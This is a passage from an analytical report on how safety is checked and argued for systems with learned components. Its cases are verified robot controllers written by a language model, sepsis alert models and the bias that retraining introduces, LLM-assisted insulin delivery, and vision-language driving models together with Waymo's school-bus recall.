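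| Mars rover scheduler | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Long games of Pac-Man | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary decision tree also passed every rover case, so the rover result is less impressive than it looks. In Pac-Man, the plan had to keep the chance of being caught at or below 56 per cent. Claude Haiku's plans passed for games of up to 20 moves, but no controller passed for longer ones. At 50 moves, the limit was only 0.9 percentage points above the lowest achievable chance, so almost any imperfection would make a plan fail. For games of 25 or 30 moves, all 13 of the system's attempts to write a new plan failed and it postponed those games, which is the right response wherever waiting is safe.

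Without the feedback and repairs, the plans were much worse. Claude Haiku's first drafts passed on only 50 per cent of the random grids they were written for and 37 per cent of the patterned ones. The reason to trust the accepted plans is therefore the checking, not the language model's skill.

Checking a stored plan took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took 808 seconds. Calculating a separate plan for each grid took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored one. On patterned grids, reusing a new plan saved as much time as writing it had taken after about nine maps of 10 × 10 squares, or three of 14 × 14. Stored plans covered about 85 per cent of the tasks in three sequences of 12 that the researchers chose, and about 95 per cent in randomly drawn sequences.

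These plans largely avoid the problem of expired approvals. No language model runs during the task, and PRISM has checked the rules for every state the robot could reach, so the robot can respond at once when the object moves. A change that the mathematical description leaves out, such as a newly locked door, can still invalidate PRISM's result.

A verified plan can also be unsafe if its requirements are too lax. The grid robot's plan can pass verification even if the robot hits the moving object on the way to a goal in 30 per cent of runs, which would be unacceptable for a robot among people.

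The guarantee depends above all on an accurate description of the environment, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a plan includes two moves that each cause a collision if the robot slips left. With the assumed slip probability of 0.15, the chance of avoiding a collision is 0.85² = 0.72, which meets the 0.7 requirement. If the floor is wet and the true probability is 0.20, the chance is 0.8² = 0.64, which does not meet it. PRISM would still approve the plan because its calculation uses 0.15.

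*Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find and correct such errors in systems that rely on a fast predictive model. Its example is a hospital robot that escorts patients. The model might predict that a certain speed will work when the battery will actually run out and leave a patient unattended. After each adaptation, a slower and more accurate simulator examines the same situation in the background. If the two disagree, the system generates more training examples near the error and retrains the fast model. The paper reports average gains of about 7 and 11 per cent across two test systems. However, the correction comes only after the robot has acted, and using the simulator would require separate evidence that it represents the hospital accurately.

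## Sepsis prediction from vital signs and clinical notes

The web-server and sensor-network experiments used simulated systems, so mistakes harmed nobody. Hospitals already use learned components that influence the care of real patients. Some of these predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, report over 48 million cases and about 11 million deaths a year. Antibiotics and fluids help most when started early, but the early signs of sepsis, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur in heart failure, internal bleeding and many other conditions.

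A sepsis alert on a screen redirects work across a department. A nurse reassesses the patient, a doctor may order blood tests and start antibiotics, and the patient may take one of the few intensive-care beds. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which uses records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, points out that alert thresholds often ignore how much work staff can take on. If a team can assess four patients an hour and the threshold flags ten, six have to wait, and one of them may have sepsis.

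### How COMPOSER-LLM decides

COMPOSER-LLM, from the University of California San Diego, adds a language model to an earlier neural network called COMPOSER. It works in five steps:

1. Every hour, COMPOSER reads the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, medicines and other illnesses. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours.
2. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 does not. Scores in between go to the language model, Mixtral 8x7B.
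3. For each of about 50 signs, such as fever or jaundice, software finds the five passages in the clinical notes that are closest in meaning. The language model answers whether the sign is present and gives a short reason. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. A calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it.
5. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

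The ranking uses Bayes' rule:

P(disease | signs) ∝ P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × …

Suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common. Fever occurs in 80 per cent of sepsis cases and 10 per cent of heart failure cases, and low urine output occurs in 50 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. A patient with both signs is then ten times as likely to have sepsis as heart failure, because (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.4) = 10. This calculation assumes the signs are independent within each disease, so if they usually appear together, it counts almost the same evidence twice.

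In this design, the language model cannot cancel an alert for a patient who scores above 0.75 or raise one for a patient who scores below 0.5. It extracts facts, and the calculator makes the diagnosis. When the researchers instead asked the model directly whether patients in the uncertain range had sepsis, the system performed much worse, detecting only 34 per cent of septic patients.

### What the tests measured

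The researchers tuned the system on emergency visits from September 2023 and tested it on visits from the following three months. They then ran it on live data from 754 visits in May and June 2024. In the table, sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the system raised an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that were correct.

| Measure | COMPOSER, past records | COMPOSER-LLM, past records | COMPOSER, live data | COMPOSER-LLM, live data |
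|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Precision | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

At the rates measured on past records, a 20-bed unit would have about 4 false alarms a day instead of 18, with almost the same sensitivity. Performance did not drop in live use, even though notes are often unfinished when the system has to read them.

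But the live deployment was silent, meaning that nurses never saw the system's alerts, so the study did not test whether the alerts help patients.

The precision figures are also too high. The system sends an alert if sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five, and the researchers counted correct alerts by the same rule, but they counted a false alert only if sepsis ranked first for a patient without it. Suppose that, for every 53 correct and 47 false alerts counted this way, another 47 patients without sepsis had it ranked second to fifth and also met the infection condition. Nurses would see 147 alerts, and precision would be 36 per cent instead of 53.

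The study included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once. It left out septic patients who never scored that high instead of counting them as misses, so the true sensitivity is probably lower than reported. The false-alarm rate for a whole department should also be lower, because the excluded patients could not have set off an alarm.

Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts would be useful even when a patient doesn't have sepsis. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the system raises alerts in the uncertain range only when the notes suggest such an infection, so some of these alerts may only repeat what a doctor has already written.

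### When nurses saw the alerts

The evidence about patients comes from a study of the original COMPOSER, which has no language model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients treated before COMPOSER's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 treated in the five months after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

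After the launch, 9.5 per cent of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for the season, patients' ages, other illnesses and similar factors predicted 11.4 per cent without the alerts, which implies 22 lives saved. But the death rate before the launch was 10.3 per cent, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

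The result is plausible because 53.4 per cent of patients received the full recommended treatment, compared with an expected 48.4 per cent. Boussina and colleagues did not randomise the alerts or measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

### The Epic model in 2021 and now

A much more widely used model comes from Epic, a maker of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen septic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model detected 33 per cent of septic patients, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.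 Since 7 per cent of all stays involved sepsis, an alert was only weak evidence that a patient had it.

Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Later studies support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results from more than 900,000 cases and found 0.65.

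Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to detect 60 per cent of septic patients, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic.

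The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to the current model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. The current version also needs local testing, because the threshold that detected 60 per cent of septic patients was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Without suppression of repeat alerts, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

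### How a successful alert spoils its own data

Suppose a group of patients has a 50 per cent risk of septic shock without early treatment, and treatment after an alert halves the risk to 25 per cent. The model correctly predicts 50 per cent, staff respond, and the records show that a quarter of the patients went into shock. A new model trained on those records learns a risk of 25 per cent. If the alert threshold is 30 per cent, it stops alerting, staff stop treating these patients early, and the risk returns to 50 per cent. The next retraining starts the cycle again:

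| Period | Predicted risk | Alert | Cases of shock per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | Yes | 250 |
| After one retraining | 25% | No | 500 |
| After two retrainings | 50% | Yes | 250 |

The model itself has caused a distribution shift, even though the patients and the disease have not changed. Testing it on more records from the first period would confirm the misleading 25 per cent, because those records show what happens when staff respond to an alert. To decide whether to send an alert, the hospital needs to know what would happen without one.

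Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this cycle mathematically. Let ρₑ be the prediction for one kind of patient after e retrainings. Then

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

where h(ρ) is the risk that remains after staff have responded to a prediction of ρ. Higher predictions lead to more treatment and so to lower recorded risk, which means that h slopes downwards. If its slope is −1 or steeper at the point where h(ρ) = ρ, the predictions end up swinging between two values. If staff respond gradually enough, the predictions settle.

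Predictions that settle on a stable value are not necessarily good for patients. Suppose staff treat more intensively as the predicted risk ρ rises, so that the risk remaining after treatment is h(ρ) = 0.5 × (1 − ρ). Successive models predict 50, 25, 37.5 and 31 per cent, approaching 33. At 33 per cent the model is perfectly accurate, because it predicts the risk that remains after staff respond to its prediction. But patients were better off under the first model, when the remaining risk was 25 per cent. Liley and colleagues assume that each new model learns only from the latest period and that the population stays the same.

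Feedback can also make a prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts 9 per cent for some transplant patients, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. Retrained on these deaths, the model predicts 0 per cent for similar patients, even if better machines could now save some of them.

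### Evidence from simulations and hospitals

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated these effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The researchers held a mortality model's sensitivity at 90 per cent and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified. Specificity fell by 9 to 39 per cent after a single retraining. It fell by 8 to 15 per cent when they trained the model after a kidney-injury model had already influenced treatment. Using one model can therefore degrade the data for another. No method of updating the models worked in every case.

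*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of intensive-care records in which repeated model updates could raise the false-positive rate while the area under the curve, the usual summary figure, looked stable.

There is much less evidence from working hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested whether the new Epic model changed how often records showed sepsis and found no significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because all four health systems had already used alerts from the old version. Alerts could also raise and lower the recorded rate by similar amounts, leaving it unchanged. They may lower it by prompting early treatment that prevents the organ damage that defines sepsis, and raise it by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that researchers use to identify sepsis in the records.

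The San Diego team planned to retrain COMPOSER if its measured performance fell below set thresholds, but had not needed to by the time Boussina and colleagues reported their results. If early treatment prevents many predicted cases, precision appears to fall, which could trigger retraining on data that count those prevented cases as false alarms. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, identify the same problem for any monitoring that compares predictions with outcomes clinicians have tried to prevent.

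### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate a score. Their outcomes show the risk without alerts, but they lose whatever benefit the alerts bring. In the example above, holding out 50 of 1,000 patients would give an estimated risk of 50 per cent, give or take 14 points, and lead to about 12 extra cases of shock. Holding out 400 would narrow the margin to 5 points but lead to about 100 extra cases. The smaller group would be enough here, since even the low end of its range, 36 per cent, is above the alert threshold. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, present ways to calculate the best size for a hold-out set and apply them to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

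A hospital could instead briefly pause the alerts for everyone. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that this may leave a dedicated team without work, and recommend a randomised trial where possible. Trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

Statistical corrections require fewer resources but need suitable data. A common method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. It fails if every patient above a threshold gets treatment, because those patients have no untreated counterparts. Chen and colleagues developed a method that uses both groups in a randomised trial, reweighting the treated patients to represent what would have happened without treatment. In their tests, it picked the better of two models more reliably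 than an analysis of the control group alone, but it still requires a randomised trial.

Another approach is to include treatment in the model, so that it predicts risk both with and without early antibiotics. The hospital then has to record who received what and when, and assume that it has recorded everything that influenced the decision to treat. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* also reports that retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone, though old records may reflect outdated care. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the researchers behind the 2023 simulation recommend that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. This seems the obvious place to start, because the statistical corrections depend on those records.

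### Insulin control without a clinician in the loop

Automated insulin delivery acts on the patient directly. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin to control their blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin causes damage over years, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours. No clinician can approve hundreds of doses a day, so the limits have to be in the software.

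In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, a paper for the 2026 European Control Conference, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues add a language model to an automated insulin controller. The main controller is a small neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. Every three minutes it reads the glucose level, its recent change, the time and the amount of insulin still acting in the body. The insulin amount gives the network information about its own earlier treatment, which a retrained sepsis model often lacks.

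The language model, Falcon-RW-1B, reads a line of text with the glucose level, the time and any carbohydrates the patient has announced, and recommends a dose. Software then blends the two outputs:

- If the network is confident and the two rates differ by less than 0.01 units per minute, the network's rate applies.
- If the network is very uncertain, the language model gets 60 per cent of the weight.
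- In all other cases, each gets half.

The researchers describe the network as mainly in control when its confidence is high. But whenever its output differs from the language model's by 0.01 units per minute or more, the language model has at least half the weight, despite its advisory role.

Fixed rules then limit the blended rate. The pump stops when glucose is below 90 mg/dL and delivers at most 0.02 units per minute between 90 and 110. Above 110, the maximum is 2 units per minute. The rate can change by at most 0.03 units per minute at each step, and a lower cap applies for half an hour after glucose falls below 70.

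These rules apply whatever the language model recommends, but they are loose. If a faulty blended command were set to the maximum while glucose stayed above 110 mg/dL, the pump could go from zero to 0.3 units per minute in half an hour and deliver about 5 units. After an hour the total would be about 19 units, a third of what the virtual patients received in a day. Stopping the pump at 90 mg/dL might then be too late, because insulin already under the skin keeps working.

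The tests used ten virtual adults, each over 20 simulated days:

| Average result | Conventional controller | Neural network | Network with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 59.2% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 22.7% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Insulin per day | 20.7 units | 49.6 units | 56.9 units |

One virtual patient was a serious exception to the averages, as adding the language model raised the time below 70 mg/dL from 0.3 to 11.3 per cent, or from about 4 minutes a day to 2.7 hours. The conventional controller was also a weak comparison, because it used the simulator's default settings. Lops and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come simply from giving more insulin.

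The language model probably contributed no medical knowledge. The researchers trained it on artificial examples in which the dose was 0.05 × (glucose − 100) plus random noise. Carbohydrates and time appeared in the text but had no effect on the dose. One line of ordinary code could produce the same recommendations more reliably, but the researchers did not test that alternative. All the evidence comes from simulation, and nobody has validated the language model on clinical data.

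### Whether a clinician's override is a safeguard

Unlike an insulin command, a sepsis alert affects treatment only if a person acts on it. In San Diego, the nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55 per cent of cases and closed only 5.9 per cent of alerts without a reply.

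That level of attention depends on a manageable workload. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older rule-based tool that produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged from it. Overrides offer no protection when clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, because they then dismiss correct alerts along with false ones.

A clinician's reply to a sepsis alert is linked to how soon the patient gets antibiotics and whether they survive. In Boussina and colleagues' statistical model, an 80-year-old man with certain other characteristics would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor, and after 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in a five-hospital study of another system, TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points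 lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Neither comparison proves that the reply caused the difference, because clinicians probably respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill.

A nurse who overrides the alert by mistake can also disable it for hours. In San Diego, replying "no infection suspected" silenced the alert for 8 hours, and replying that a doctor would be notified silenced it for 12, apparently whether or not the nurse reached one. In the past records used in the COMPOSER-LLM study, half of the septic patients developed sepsis within 3.2 hours of arrival. Silencing the alert for less time would catch more of these mistakes but would add to the workload that causes them.

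Overreliance is harder to detect, because a clinician who follows a wrong alert looks cooperative. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of possible diagnoses could reduce overreliance by reminding staff of alternatives, but their silent test could not show whether it does. Boussina and colleagues did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so their study cannot show how often nurses and doctors acted on a false alarm.

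Staff may also come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. At 71 per cent sensitivity, the model gave no alert for 29 of every 100 septic patients in the study, which leaves clinicians with nothing to override. Someone has to notice these patients' illness independently, and that becomes less likely if staff rely on the model to flag it. A clinician who relies on the same vital signs and notes as the model may miss the same patients.

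The override therefore helps filter out false alarms, but it is weak evidence that the whole system is safe. For stronger evidence, a hospital would have to measure how often clinicians reject correct alerts, accept false ones and miss patients for whom no alert appears. Doctors could review a random sample of each group, including patients with low scores, whom the San Diego review of 50 false alarms left out.

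## Driving systems that combine sensors and language in one model

A driverless car has to act on its own interpretation of the road, without a person to question it first. Developers traditionally divided driving among separate programs. Perception lists the objects and lane markings around the car, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path. A vision-language-action model does all three in one learned component, which takes in text and camera images or other sensor data and produces a path or a control command.

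### From camera images to a path

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes how Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo, works. A language model reads images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and a written prompt. It then writes a short text giving a driving decision and its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. Another network, the action expert, produces a series of accelerations and curvatures, and ordinary calculation turns these into a path. For example, at 10 metres per second, a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a bend with a radius of 50 metres) turns the car by about 11 degrees per second.

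The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in steps. To train it, developers mix a known correct action a with random noise ε, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the correct action. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the correct action a. Suppose the correct acceleration is −2 on the model's scale and the noise is 1. The direction is then −3, and ten steps of −0.3 take the value from 1 to −2. On the road the correct action is unknown, so the network has to infer the direction from the scene.

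The written reasoning adds delay because the model produces it one word fragment at a time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) treats reasoning as the first bottleneck to remove and the action expert's repeated steps as the next. Text visible in a scene can also change how such a model behaves.

### Research models and cars in service

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, published a research model called EMMA in 2024. EMMA takes route instructions such as "turn left" in words and writes its outputs as text, including its path, which it gives as a list of coordinates. Its only sensor input was camera images, although Waymo's taxis also carry laser and radar sensors. The same year, the British company Wayve tested LINGO-2 on public roads. That model drove the car and wrote a running commentary on its driving.

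Nvidia evaluated *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) mainly on its own data and planned to release it for other researchers to use. All three are research models, although companies may build parts of them into products.

In December 2025 Waymo described a design for its driverless taxis that lies between older modular systems and a single model. A fast branch combines camera, laser and radar data, while a slower vision-language branch helps with unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. The parts exchange explicit objects and road features as well as learned numbers that people cannot interpret. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence about this mixed design and its predecessors, not about how safely EMMA or Alpamayo would drive.

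### When there is no boundary to attach a guarantee to

In a modular safety case, such as the one for the emergency-braking system, engineers can add the failure rate for wrong object lists (a) to the failure rate for unsafe paths chosen from correct lists (b).

Measuring b is the hard part. In a modular car the planner receives only the object list, so a team can test it on millions of invented lists without producing any images. Alpamayo's action expert reads the language model's internal numbers, which depend on the images, the car's movements and every word. A team could train the model to print an object list as well, and could then measure a. But invented lists would no longer work as tests, so the team could measure b only by running the whole model on complete scenes. The sum still holds, but measuring b now takes about as much work as establishing the claim the sum was meant to support.

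Retraining a single driving model may change both how it reads signs and how fast it approaches them, so the team cannot easily tell which earlier test results are still valid. If the sign detector is a separate component, the team can replace it and argue that the planner is unchanged.

Developers accept these drawbacks because a list of objects leaves out information. The list may have no field for a pedestrian's glance or a driver's wave, but a single model can learn to use both.

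### The developers' reply

Developers answer that they can check a joint model in other ways. The first is to have it output intermediate results, such as objects and predicted movements, that engineers and software can compare with reality. These results help a great deal in diagnosing faults but are weaker as a guarantee of safety, since the model can list a pedestrian correctly and still fail to account for them when choosing a path.

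A separate program can also check every proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo's design includes such a layer, and Nvidia's driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional driving program alongside the learned one. This is another use of runtime assurance. How much safety it adds depends on whether the checker has its own way of detecting obstacles. The checker also enforces only the rules it contains, so one that tests only for collisions and speeding could approve a path that illegally passes a stopped school bus.

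Simulation can supply thousands of school-bus encounters in a night and let the model's choices affect what happens next, but the simulated children and drivers behave as the simulator's designers expected. Fleet statistics avoid this problem because they come from real streets, but they are available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

### Whether a written explanation reveals the cause

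A model that generates explanations of its actions seems to offer another check. If Alpamayo generates text stating that it is stopping for a pedestrian, an investigator might take that as the reason it stopped.

The way developers train the model gives little reason to think that its written reasoning causes the car's behaviour. They train the language model to reproduce reference explanations, which Nvidia produced with a mixture of automatic labelling and human work, and separately train the action expert to reproduce reference driving. A further round of training rewards agreement between the explanations and the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* presents this as ensuring that the reasoning is consistent with the car's behaviour. Consistency is useful, but it does not show that the reasoning causes the behaviour. A car may brake because the vehicle in front has braked while the text mentions a pedestrian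 who happens to be there, and the text would still be consistent with the braking.

The model writes its explanation before the action expert starts, so the action expert can use it when producing the path. But the action expert also has the internal record of the images and the car's movements, so the path can depend on information that isn't in the explanation.

To check whether a model's written explanation affects the car's path, testers could keep the images fixed, replace "stop for the bus" with "continue past the bus", and see whether the path changes. If it does not, the original sentence probably did not affect the path. They could also leave out the text and remove the pedestrian from the images. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not necessary for braking, although the pedestrian might have been enough without the other vehicle. If the path follows every text edit, then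 text can influence the model, but the original explanation may still have left out the main cause.

An explanation gives investigators a good lead and a convenient way to search millions of recordings. It should not count as evidence of cause in a safety case until tests like these support it for the same kind of scene.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car passed close to students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and went past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles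 a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature made the cars move when they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo does not specify in the filing whether the new prediction method was a retrained network or rewritten code.

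The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Events then followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds while the stop arm is still out |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
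| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo owns every car, so it could update them all in under two weeks without contacting customers. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The diagnosis supports the developers' case for readable intermediate results. Engineers could find the specific wrong conclusion, that the car was blocking the bus, in those results. Without them, they would have had to infer it from the car's behaviour. The episode also shows that checking paths for collisions does not catch every error. According to Waymo, the systems that detect and avoid people were working normally while its cars drove past the buses.

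### After the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. It had documented 19 incidents of the company's driverless cars illegally passing school buses when Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied. By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents and was repeating its request, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

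The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that met a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

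On these facts, the January car did not repeat the September mistake, because it stopped and moved again only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The fix may therefore have removed the fault that Waymo identified without removing the danger. Even if the car no longer classifies itself as blocking the bus, it could still drive off when it needs to stay stopped to protect a child.

The cause of the other incidents cannot be inferred from one case. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the software fix was adequate and why incidents continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix was fully in place, though the total is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted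 Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Waymo has also defended itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, it said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, and that it aims to drive better than people around school buses. The conduct of the five other drivers on 12 January suggests that this is not a demanding standard. The comparison also leaves out that a software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas those drivers made separate mistakes.

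### What the update did to the earlier evidence

Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Those miles included the feature for clearing the road, which had not caused this behaviour before, but not its use with the new prediction method. The fault lay in how one part used the other's output, so each could have passed its own tests, and the new method may well have been more accurate on average.

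The miles driven before this release remained good evidence about the brakes, the sensors and probably much of the ordinary driving. But someone had to make a new case that they still applied to behaviour that depended on predicting other road users. Waymo evaluates every candidate release before approving it, and this one passed.

Road evidence about the new version accumulated quickly in miles, but the relevant count is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. The 12 citations fell within seven weeks, in which the fleet covered about 14 million miles, or one for every 1.2 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a repaired version did better, Waymo would need about 3.5 million miles without a citation, which is less than two weeks of driving. But if those two weeks fell in the school holidays, the mileage would not show that the repair worked. Citations also depend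 on a police officer or a camera noticing the violation.

### UL 4600 and its safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, and it lists many hazards and weak arguments that the case must address. It does not set a minimum mileage or a pass mark for driving skill.

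The standard also requires developers to keep testing the safety case after release, through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim, unlike an ordinary performance figure such as average braking smoothness. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or its support has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer then has to change the vehicle, narrow its operating conditions or correct the argument.

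The indicators below are invented, but they show how the method would apply to school buses:

| Claim | Indicator | Event that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm | Early departures per 10,000 encounters | The case of 22 September |
| The car recognises when it is blocking another vehicle | Share of such conclusions that reviewers find wrong | The effect of the August release |
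| Remote assistants answer correctly | Share of answers that recordings contradict | The "No" of 12 January |
| The fix ended the early departures | Early departures after 17 November | The later incidents |

Crash statistics would have missed all four because none involved a crash. Waymo's monitoring detected the first event and then a rise in the rate, much as an indicator should. But eight weeks passed between the first event and the last car's update. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. A threshold agreed in advance could have triggered a temporary response sooner, such as keeping cars away from bus routes when children are travelling.

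An indicator also needs evidence from outside the component it tests. On 12 January a human told the car that there was no active school bus, so a program that relied on that answer would have recorded no violation. The NTSB could reconstruct the event from video, and the bus carried its own cameras. Indicators also miss claims that nobody thought to write down, so complaints from a school district matter more than their small number suggests.

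### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

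The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
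| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

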